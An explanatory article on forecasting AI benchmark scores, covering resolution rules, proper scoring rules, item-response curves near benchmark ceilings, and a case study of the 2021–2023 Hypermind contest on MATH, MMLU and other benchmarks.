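# Forecasting progress on machine-learning benchmarks: which tasks remain hard

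## What a benchmark forecast predicts and how it is scored

A benchmark forecast predicts how well artificial-intelligence (AI) systems will score on a standard test at a later date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One well-known benchmark, MATH, consists of difficult high-school mathematics problems, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Other benchmarks use multiple-choice exams, bugs from real software projects or chores on a desktop computer. Since about 2019, people have forecast such scores in prize contests, in surveys and with statistical models. Benchmark scores appeal to forecasters partly because they are dated numbers, so anyone can later check how far off a forecast was.

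Forecasters usually predict the state of the art, meaning the best score that any system has credibly achieved on a benchmark by a given date.

### The state of the art as a record

The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest published score, so it depends on who tries the benchmark and who publishes, as well as on what the systems can do. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best 2025 score on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might plausibly have scored higher if anyone had run them, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by the research group Epoch AI.

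Developers can also withhold results. Many forecasters expected them to do so on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, because they thought a high score would bring unwelcome scrutiny. High scores appeared anyway, and Epoch AI lists this expectation among the likely reasons the Cybench forecasts were too low. Existing results can also go unnoticed. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told survey participants the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%.

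A model's score also depends on how the tester runs the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, varied between 74% and 80% with the configuration of the testing software. On tests where a model works through many steps, the score also depends heavily on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its task, runs its commands and returns the results. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that such differences make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. Companies also vary their set-ups. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic used all 500 for its Claude 4 models and then changed the reasoning setting and the number of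 trials for later models.

A record score can reflect a lucky run or generous settings as well as a capable system, so the record can rise gradually just because more people have tried.

### Resolution rules

A forecasting question is resolved when the actual outcome settles it under rules written in advance. Those rules can change the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a question asks for the best score on a 500-problem mathematics test "by the end of June". In May a company reports that its new model scores 62%, or 81% with a calculator program. Meanwhile, the test's makers have corrected some faulty problems, and the model scores 66% on the corrected version without the calculator. On 3 July a competitor publishes a score of 70% on the original version, without tools.

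| Tools allowed | Test version | Closing date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 30 June | 62% |
| No | Repaired | 30 June | 66% |
| No | Original | 7 July | 70% |
| Yes | Original | 30 June | 81% |

The same events give four different answers, nearly 20 points apart, so a forecaster who understood AI progress perfectly could still lose by misreading the rules.

Actual forecasting questions have rules meant to close these gaps. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) reproduces the rules for a forecast of MATH scores. A model may write out its working and may train on anything except the test set. The developer need not release the model, but the score must appear in a paper or an official company announcement. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who had commissioned the original contest, was to settle ambiguous cases, and he admitted that both making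 and resolving a forecast was "perhaps a bit sketchy". Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, because a working engineer cannot check each try against the hidden tests. This rule excluded a 71.7% score from OpenAI's o3 model, which was the best of five tries. The group also tied the Cybench question to the benchmark's original 40 tasks, in case its makers changed the set.

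That last precaution is sensible because benchmarks change. Epoch AI notes that a July 2025 update to OSWorld, a test of computer use, altered most of its tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a 12 June 2026 update to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. Scores from before and after that update are not really scores on the same test.

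Naming a single source and a time can limit disputes over how a question is settled. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, that one dashboard shows at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on the closing day. A higher score announced elsewhere does not count unless the dashboard shows it. Organisers can also withdraw a question. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* lists its part on FrontierMath's hardest tier as annulled.

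### Forecasts as probability distributions

A forecast of a single score, such as 73%, doesn't show how surprised the forecaster would be by 60% or 90%. Contests therefore usually ask for a probability distribution over the possible scores. Steinhardt gave his in percentiles. For the best MATH score on 30 June 2023, he put a 10% chance on a result below 55%, a 50% chance on a result below 73%, and a 10% chance on a result above 90%. The middle score, 73%, is the median, which the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The outer two, 55% and 90%, mark an 80% credible interval, a range that the forecaster believes has an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

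Organisers often combine many forecasts into one. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, for example, takes the median of all the forecasters' medians. This gives a single typical guess but discards each forecaster's stated uncertainty.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals on a hundred unrelated questions, about 80 of them will contain the outcome. Checking this takes many questions, which benchmark forecasters rarely have. Epoch AI found that 70% of the forecasters' 80% intervals for Cybench contained the final score, against 87% for SWE-bench Verified. But all the intervals for a benchmark are checked against the same score, so these percentages depend on that one score as well as on the forecasters' calibration.

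Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve, because someone who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use "sharpness" to mean how concentrated a forecast is, and aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is easy to write one that rewards exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, gives the example of a rule in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has an 80% chance of passing some threshold. Saying 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while saying 100% scores 0.80.

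A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is strictly proper. Metaculus uses a rescaled version in which a fifty-fifty forecast scores zero. On that scale, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely can expect +28 points by reporting 80%, but −34 by reporting 99%. Because a benchmark score can take any value in a range, the rule uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome.

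Intervals have a proper rule of their own, and it shows plainly how overconfidence costs points. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, the interval score of Gneiting and Raftery is

penalty = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed it,

where α is the probability left outside the interval. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each point of miss costs 10. Suppose Ana forecasts 60% to 85% and Ben forecasts 70% to 76%. If the score turns out to be 74%, Ana's penalty is 25 and Ben's is 6. If it turns out to be 83%, Ana still pays 25, but Ben pays 6 + 10 × 7 = 76.

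The factor of 10 is chosen so that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true 80% interval. Raising the top of the interval by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes about 10 points if the outcome lies above the top. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of an outcome above the top exceeds 10%, and the expected penalty is lowest when that chance equals 10%. By the same argument, the best bottom is where the chance of a lower outcome is 10%, which leaves an 80% chance that the outcome falls inside the interval.

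### Two baselines

A forecast's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Any forecaster should be able to beat two simple methods. The no-change forecast predicts that the benchmark record will stay the same, and trend extrapolation predicts that it will continue along its recent trend. In mid-2022, the record on MATH was 50.3%, so the no-change forecast for a year later was also 50.3%. The record had been 6.9% in March 2021 and, by Steinhardt's estimate, had risen by about 2.9 points a month, so trend extrapolation gave 85.1%. Much of the forecaster's work was choosing a prediction between those numbers and deciding how confident to be in it.

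Weather forecasters measure improvement over a baseline with a skill score:

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score).

If the no-change forecast misses by 20 points and the forecaster misses by 5, the skill on that measure is 0.75. A skill of zero means the forecaster did no better than the no-change forecast, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse. Gneiting and Raftery warn that raw scores are comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations, since some quantities are easier to predict than others. Their example is the weather at different places and seasons, but the same applies to benchmarks, where a small average error may reflect good judgement or an easy set of questions.

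### What goes into a forecast

Steinhardt's forecasts came from a one-hour exercise with his research group, and he published the reasoning behind them. His reasoning covers the usual inputs for both MATH and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects.

- The benchmark's own history gives a starting rate. MMLU had gained roughly 1.2 points a month, though the figure depended a good deal on which results one chose to measure between.
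- The history of other benchmarks suggests how that rate will change. Scores often leap at first and then climb more slowly, so Steinhardt guessed that MATH would progress at 60% of its earlier pace, which gives 71% after a year.
- Some known improvements may still be waiting for someone to combine them. DeepMind's Chinchilla model held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Google's Minerva, a model trained on technical writing, scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla had 54.9%. Those subjects made up 19 of the 57, so a system with both strengths would gain about 6.7 points and reach 74.2% with no new idea at all. He thought it about 65% likely that someone would build one within the year.
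- New models arrive at an uncertain rate. Steinhardt counted six record-setting language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is 18%.
- Laboratories put more effort into some tests than others. He expected about 1.1 large papers a year aimed at mathematics, which left a 33% chance of none. Allowing for the overlap between general and mathematical work, he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%.

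He combined these by intuition rather than by formula. His first median for MATH was 71%, which he raised to 73% after seeing the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 74%. Laboratories' effort is perhaps the hardest input to judge from outside. In the 2025 survey, some forecasters expected fast gains on SWE-bench Verified because companies were visibly competing on it, but Epoch AI observes that their forecasts were somewhat too high.

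### Ceiling, headroom and saturation

A straight trend line can predict impossible scores. The MATH line, for example, would have passed 100% before the end of 2023. A benchmark's ceiling, the highest score that a system can reach in practice, is often below 100% because some answer keys or tests are wrong. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, so its ceiling is probably between 90% and 95%. Some forecasters overlook such limits. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, but the estimated maximum for the whole benchmark is 1.82, and some participants in the 2025 survey predicted more than that.

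Headroom is the distance between the state of the art and the ceiling. The record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% at the end of 2025, which left roughly 9 to 14 points of headroom. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers have also devised a formal index of saturation.

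## Why a nearly solved benchmark is easy to forecast

When systems already score close to a benchmark's ceiling, fast and slow progress over the next year lead to almost the same score. A forecaster can therefore predict the score well even while very unsure how much AI will improve. A curve from educational testing makes this argument precise and helps show where it fails.

### The logistic curve

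Item response theory, a method for analysing exams, places test-takers and questions on one scale. Each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve as ability overtakes difficulty. For an AI system's score on a whole benchmark, the curve is

score = g + (c − g) · σ(k(ability − difficulty)).

- g is the score a system would get by guessing. It is 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and close to zero when systems must write their own answers.
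- c is the ceiling.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) = 0.5, a system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores halfway between g and c.
- k is the steepness. If all the tasks are about equally hard, systems go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them over a small range of ability, so k is large. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a small k.

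Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, apply this curve to single questions. They credit the version with both g and c to Barton and Lord (1981), who used c to allow for accidental mistakes by able people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit a simpler version, with g = 0 and c = 1, to whole benchmarks to produce a capability index, a single number for a system's general ability.

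Real scores follow a logistic curve only roughly. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about as well. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a logistic curve best fitted record scores over time for MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, but a straight line best fitted those for MATH. The argument here depends only on gains shrinking as scores approach the ceiling, and under the cut-off line gains stop when scores reach it.

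### A worked example

Suppose g = 0, c = 1 and k = 1. Then ability minus difficulty equals the log-odds of the score p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 95% about 2.9, and a score of 5% about −2.9.

Suppose a forecaster expects ability to rise by 3 log-odds over the next year, give or take 2. That would be fast, but the record on MATH rose by about 2.6 log-odds between March 2021 and mid-2022. The table shows where different benchmarks would end up.

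| Score now | After a rise of 1 | After a rise of 3 | After a rise of 5 | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.4 points |
| 5% | 13% | 51% | 89% | 76 points |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.3% | 26 points |
| 80% | 92% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 8 points |
| 95% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 99.96% | 2 points |

The forecaster is equally unsure about ability in every row. But the score on the benchmark at 5% could end up almost anywhere, while the range for the one at 95% is only 2 points wide. If the forecaster treats each range as an 80% interval and the result falls inside it, the interval penalty from the previous section is 76 for the first benchmark and 2 for the second.

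A starting score of 5% is close to the worst case for this forecaster, because the score is expected to rise to the middle of the curve, where the curve is steepest. In general, a benchmark is hardest to forecast when systems will have solved about half of it by the closing date.

### How much a score reveals about ability

Near the ceiling, a score is also a poor guide to ability. With g = 0 and c = 1, the slope of the curve at score p is k·p(1 − p). If k = 1, a rise in ability of 0.1 adds about 2.5 points at a score of 50%, but only half a point at 95%.

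Chance also affects scores. On a benchmark of n independent tasks of similar difficulty, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This noise shrinks near the ends too, but more slowly than the slope does. Dividing the noise by the slope gives the standard error of the ability estimate:

error in ability = 1 / (k√(n·p(1 − p))).

Statisticians define information as one over the square of this error, so the information here is n·k²·p(1 − p). It is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. With 500 tasks and k = 1, the error in ability is about 0.09 at a score of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%. A benchmark would need about 25 times as many tasks to measure ability as precisely at a score of 99% as at 50%.

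Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so a few tasks can still be informative when the average score is high. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to each question. They simulated a model improving during training and calculated which questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, best measured its ability. The best questions were very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end. Some questions don't help at all. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions, 8% of their collection, because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one.

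A guessing score above zero or a ceiling below 100% narrows the range of informative scores. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which includes both limits in its curve, reports that a large share of questions provide almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models.

### Easy forecasts and useful forecasts

Suppose ability could rise by either 2 log-odds (slow progress) or 4 (fast progress), and we want to find out which. On a 500-task benchmark where systems start at 5%, they would solve about 140 tasks with slow progress and 371 with fast progress. If they started at 95%, they would fail about 3.5 tasks with slow progress and 0.5 with fast, and luck could easily produce that difference. The score is much easier to forecast when systems start at 95%, but it would barely help us tell slow progress from fast.

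Easy questions can also make forecasters look skilled. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the example of whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month, where odds of 99 to 1 or more against are reasonable, so a correct answer is no evidence of geopolitical insight. Similarly, correctly forecasting that a 95% benchmark score will stay above 95% doesn't show insight into AI.

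A benchmark is informative if its future score is uncertain and we would learn something about what systems can do from seeing that score. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since a score might be hard to predict only because nobody knows which companies will publish results.

An easy forecast can still be useful to someone who cares about the task itself. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that near-ceiling scores on a valid, well-designed benchmark may reflect real mastery. Forecasting such scores could help a company decide whether to hand the task over to AI, even if the forecast is little guide to the pace of AI progress.

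### Scores near zero

Scores near zero are also easy to forecast over short periods, because p(1 − p) is as small at 1% as at 99%. In the table, the benchmark at 0.01% stays below 2% even after a very good year, so the no-change forecast would do well. But as ability rises, systems at the bottom of the curve move off the flat part, while those at the top move further along it. If ability rises by between 2 and 10 log-odds over two years, the benchmark at 0.01% ends between 0.07% and 69%, while the one at 95% ends above 99%.

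It is also hard to tell how far away the steep part is. On a 300-task benchmark, a system that solves 0.01% of such tasks and one that solves 0.1% would both probably score zero. After a rise of 5 log-odds, the first would score about 1.5% and the second about 13%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that when a question is too hard for every model, its estimated difficulty tends towards infinity. Ho and colleagues similarly suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them.

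Scores that start low can jump. A commenter on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) recalled that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 alone raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Low scores are therefore easy to forecast only over short periods, and forecasters rarely know how long those periods will be.

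### The errors that remain

In the example, the benchmark that starts at 95% ends between 98.1% and 99.96%. These scores are less than two percentage points apart, but a system with the lower score fails over 50 times as often. The difference matters when a job has many steps and one failure ruins it. If each of 100 steps succeeds 98.1% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 15% of the time, compared with about 97% if each step succeeds 99.96% of the time. The failure rate on the benchmark that starts at 5% ends between 87% and 11%, a factor of only about 8. In relative terms, the failure rate is therefore harder to forecast near the ceiling.

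This objection is correct, but benchmarks rarely measure such small failure rates well. On 500 tasks, the two systems would fail about 9.5 and 0.2 tasks on average, and ten faulty tasks would hide the difference. Faulty tasks can also account for most of the apparent failures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions on which graders had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. For three benchmarks that draw on public sources, the reviewers blamed the question, the reference answer or the grading in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in the other four.

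Some benchmark questions have no single right answer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions, a test of recognising emotions in text, is irreducible because human labellers disagree. A forecast of the remaining error on such a test therefore depends partly on the labels.

### Dates on which scores cross a threshold

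A forecasting question may ask when a score will pass a threshold instead of what it will be on a given date. Being near the ceiling doesn't make the date of passing easier to forecast. In the worked example, going from 95% to 99% requires a rise of about 1.65 log-odds, which takes 4 months at 5 log-odds a year and 20 months at 1 log-odds a year. Going from 5% to 21.5% requires the same rise, so the date is equally uncertain, even though the score moves four times as far.

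A ceiling below 100% can make it much harder to predict when the record will pass a threshold. Suppose the record is 85%, the threshold is 90% and ability rises by 3 log-odds a year. If the ceiling is 100%, the record passes the threshold in about 2 months. If the ceiling is 91%, it takes about 7 months, and if the ceiling is 89%, it never does. A forecaster could predict the final score to within a few points and still not know when, or whether, the record will pass 90%.

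### Unknown ceilings

The examples so far assume a known ceiling, but forecasters usually have only a rough estimate. Estimates for SWE-bench Verified conflict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, which would put the ceiling near 84% if no model could pass those tests. But Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, so models must sometimes pass flawed tests. The previous section's estimate was higher still, at 90% to 95%.

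Such a disagreement can undo the advantage of forecasting near the ceiling. Suppose the record is 81% and the ceiling is equally likely to be 82% or 100%. With the same rise of 1 to 5 log-odds, the score ends at about 82% in the first case and between 92% and 99.8% in the second. A sensible forecast would have two peaks, and a single guess between them, such as 88%, would be wrong in both cases. Actual forecasts can also miss, as when the 2025 survey's median for SWE-bench Verified was about 7 points too high.

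Even a middling score may be close to an unknown ceiling. GPT-5.6-Sol had a reported score of 32.3% on CritPt, a set of 70 advanced physics challenges. Ansari and colleagues derived their own reference answers for 56 of them, and under their grading the model scored 82.6% with the questions unchanged. After they repaired the questions, it scored 87.5% on the 54 they kept. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the higher score is probably too high, because the reviewers looked for faults only among questions the model had failed, and removing those could only raise its score. Still, a forecaster who took 32.3% on CritPt to mean there was plenty of room for improvement might have been predicting changes in grading more than changes in ability.

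Fitting a curve to past scores is an unreliable way to find a benchmark's ceiling. Krakauer obtained plausible ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA-Diamond, but an impossible 104% for HumanEval, a programming test. Each fit used ten or fewer record scores. Fitted ceilings for single questions are unstable too. Land and Bikel describe a mislabelled question whose fitted ceiling was either 73% or zero, depending on where the fitting procedure started. They warn that a low fitted ceiling can mean that the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the question is too hard for today's best models.

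The same ambiguity affects whole benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated, rather than saturated, when the top models are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling. A new technique can then raise scores again. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected noise, and it uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling. It can therefore show that the leading models have similar scores, but not whether any of the tasks they still fail can be solved. To find that out, someone has to examine those tasks, as the physicists did.

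## The Hypermind contest on four benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In the summer of 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, close to the hardest level from which to forecast progress. Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had just commissioned six questions on Hypermind, a platform where people compete for prizes by making accurate forecasts. Four were about the state of the art on MATH and three other benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The other two concerned geopolitics, including how the largest American and Chinese machine-learning experiments would compare in size. Steinhardt announced the first forecasts that August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), on his blog Bounded Regret.

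Each question had a single $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their credible intervals as well as their medians.

### The four benchmarks

MATH tests problem-solving with 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The problems cover seven subjects, and each is rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A system must write the final answer itself, such as the fraction 2/3, so guessing rarely works. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) explains that every answer has one standard form, so a program can mark it by exact comparison. Computer-science undergraduates who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

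MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice papers for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. When its makers released it in September 2020, most models scored about 25%, the same as guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44%. The record was 49.8% when the contest began. A person who matched the 95th percentile of human test-takers in every subject would score about 89.8%.

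The other two benchmarks test vision. In Something Something v2, a system watches short videos of people handling everyday objects and has to name the action, such as pushing something from left to right. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, including cats, ships and lorries. Systems could already classify the unaltered pictures well, so forecasters predicted robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures a system still classifies correctly after an adversary has made small changes to the pixels to fool it.

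### Why MATH looked too hard

In early 2021, accuracy on MATH was low and rose very slowly with model size, although larger models did clearly better than smaller ones on most text benchmarks. The dataset's creators concluded that if this trend continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as bigger models. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt had also worried about this, which was reasonable because a test that every system fails can't show which system is better.

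The Hypermind crowd predicted 12.7% accuracy on MATH for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was startled by the last figure and was not sure his own range would have extended to 50%. Eli Lifland, a contestant who later helped to run the 2025 survey, also expected slower progress than the crowd did on both MATH and MMLU.

### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Inside the 90% interval? |
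|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Yes |

After one year, systems had nearly reached the MATH score that the crowd expected after four. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four questions unrelated, two or more results would have fallen outside the 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. But both misses were on tests of language models, so one mistaken belief about those models could explain both.

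The forecasts were still better than a prediction of no change, which would have missed by 43.4 points on MATH and 17.7 on MMLU. Relative to that baseline, the crowd's skill was about 0.13 on MATH and 0.41 on MMLU.

The error on MATH looks much larger partly because of where MATH started on the S-shaped curve. In log-odds, the crowd expected a rise of about 0.7 on MATH, and the record rose by 2.6, nearly four times as much. On MMLU, after adjusting for guessing, the crowd expected a rise of about 0.4, and the record rose by about 1.0. The crowd badly underestimated the pace on both tests, and the steepness of the curve magnified the MATH error in percentage points.

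Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the only score to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because he regarded robustness as a safety property and it was improving more slowly than the systems' abilities.

### Minerva

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). Google's team started with PaLM, a model already trained on general text, and trained it further on technical material, including scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. PaLM's largest version had 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Earlier projects had often discarded formulas when collecting web pages, but Google's team kept them. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering and used no calculator or other outside tool.

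Minerva also used majority voting. It attempted each problem many times, and its most common answer became its official one. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30 of 100 attempts and spreads the other 70 over ten wrong answers. Any single attempt is probably wrong, but voting picks the right answer because it appears 30 times and each wrong answer appears only about seven times.

According to Steinhardt's reading of the results, voting added almost 17 points on MATH, while increasing the model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters added only 7. MATH's creators had therefore been largely right that size alone would not be enough, but people were surprised by how soon somebody combined the other improvements needed. Even without voting, the largest Minerva would have solved about a third of the problems, and the Hypermind forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely.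 The improvement also extended beyond competition problems. When Lewkowycz and colleagues gave Minerva more than 200 undergraduate-level questions from physics, chemistry, economics and other subjects, it answered nearly a third correctly.

Google published the MATH result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The size of the 2022 error therefore depended on a publication date that forecasters could not have predicted from their understanding of AI. Even with the delay, their forecast for the following June would have been too low, because they expected only 21%.

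### Whether the forecasters were at fault

The contestants may not have tried hard. The prize pool averaged roughly $80 per participant for each benchmark, or $20 for each year's question. Lifland also complained that a fixed pool discouraged people from sharing their reasoning, since helping a rival could cost them money.

The website made things worse by limiting how wide a forecast could be. Lifland objected to this in 2021, before the results came in, and wrote that he would otherwise have made all his forecasts substantially wider. He said the limit had mattered little on MATH, where he had not used the full width available. He might have put more weight on high scores if the site had allowed more complicated shapes, but he was about 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would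 have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The limit may therefore explain the miss on MMLU, but probably not the one on MATH. It does less to explain why the medians were low, though another contestant recalled that the site displayed the current scores and suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasters downwards.

The contestants may also have lacked skill. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, a term for generalists with a strong measured record, but the contest seems to have been open to anyone. Steinhardt later said that his forecasters did not seem very good at questions about AI.

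A second forecast makes all these excuses less convincing. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety Forecasting, a group he chose for its good record and its interest in AI. Its members used different software, which let them draw any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%, the score Google's Minerva reached in 2022. Samotsvety made no forecast for 2022, so we can't say exactly how surprised its members should have been, but the result would presumably have been far out in the tail.

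The forecasters might have done better. One commenter on Steinhardt's review pointed out that by mid-2021 researchers had tried very few models on MATH, and none with the newer prompting methods. The commenter argued that with so little evidence, forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. By this argument, they could have kept their low medians and still avoided most of the embarrassment by being less sure of them.

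Machine-learning researchers would probably have done no better than the contestants. Steinhardt had publicly expected less progress than the crowd did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even less. There is little evidence for that belief, because hardly any of them had written down a prediction.

In the comments on Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one reader suggested that if progress keeps beating forecasts, human-level AI should also arrive sooner than forecasters expect. The reply was that MATH and MMLU supplied only a few data points, and that an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters overestimated progress.

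### How Steinhardt built his forecast for June 2023

The Hypermind contestants published so little of their reasoning that it is hard to tell where it went wrong. Steinhardt's own forecast, registered in July 2022, is much easier to analyze. Most of its inputs appeared in the first section, but how he combined them is more interesting.

For MATH, he began with Minerva and asked what a large company could improve within a year.

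- Voting is a crude way to choose among many attempts. When the 62-billion-parameter Minerva made 256 attempts at each problem, at least 68% of the problems had a correct, properly reasoned solution somewhere among them. That was 25 points more than voting achieved, so a better way of choosing could gain up to 25 points. Steinhardt found 8 easy to imagine.
- Minerva had not even gone once through all the technical text that Google had collected. More training might add about 5 points.
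- PaLM had learned from too little text for its size. Training it properly would make it about as good as a PaLM four times larger. Since an 8.7-fold increase in size had added 7 points, he guessed that this was worth about 4.
- Better ways of getting the model to reason in steps might add 3 to 5 points, and possibly 10.
- A larger model might add a couple of points, if anyone paid for one.

He did not expect all of this to happen. Assuming a large organisation tried to improve the score, his median forecast was a gain of 21 points, which would bring the record to 71%. He gave a 25% chance to a gain below 14 points and a 20% chance to one above 28.

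The historical rate, with his allowance for a slowdown, also gave 71%. He had guessed the size of the slowdown, which makes this agreement weaker evidence for the forecast. He put 12% of his probability below 55% in case the year brought no significant advance. He raised his final forecast to 73% to account for his record of underestimating progress and the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

For MMLU, Steinhardt started from 74.2%, the score he expected from a system with the strengths of both Chinchilla and Minerva. Other known improvements might add 5 points, bringing it to about 79%. Alternatively, progress at three quarters of the historical rate of 1.2 points a month would add 10.8 points over a year, bringing it to 85%. He settled on about 83%, then lowered this to 82% to allow for the possibility of a year without a record-setting language model.

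The second calculation may count some progress twice. It adds a full year of the historical trend to a combined score that no system had yet achieved, but past progress on MMLU had presumably come in part from people combining each other's advances. Starting from the actual record of 67.5%, the same trend gives only 78.3%.

### What happened by June 2023

The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. OpenAI researchers set it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* with a version of GPT-4 they had trained on mathematics. GPT-4 itself set the MMLU record of 86.4%, which was at Steinhardt's 66th percentile.

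| Benchmark | Steinhardt's median | No change | Straight trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73% | 50.3% | 85.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 82% | 67.5% | 81.9% | 86.4% |

On MATH, his median forecast missed by 3.4 points, while extending the trend in a straight line would have missed by 15.5 and assuming no change by 19.3. Most of the improvement came from expecting a slowdown. On MMLU, the extra reasoning barely improved his forecast. He missed by 4.4 points, and a straight line rising 1.2 points a month from the actual record would have missed by 4.5.

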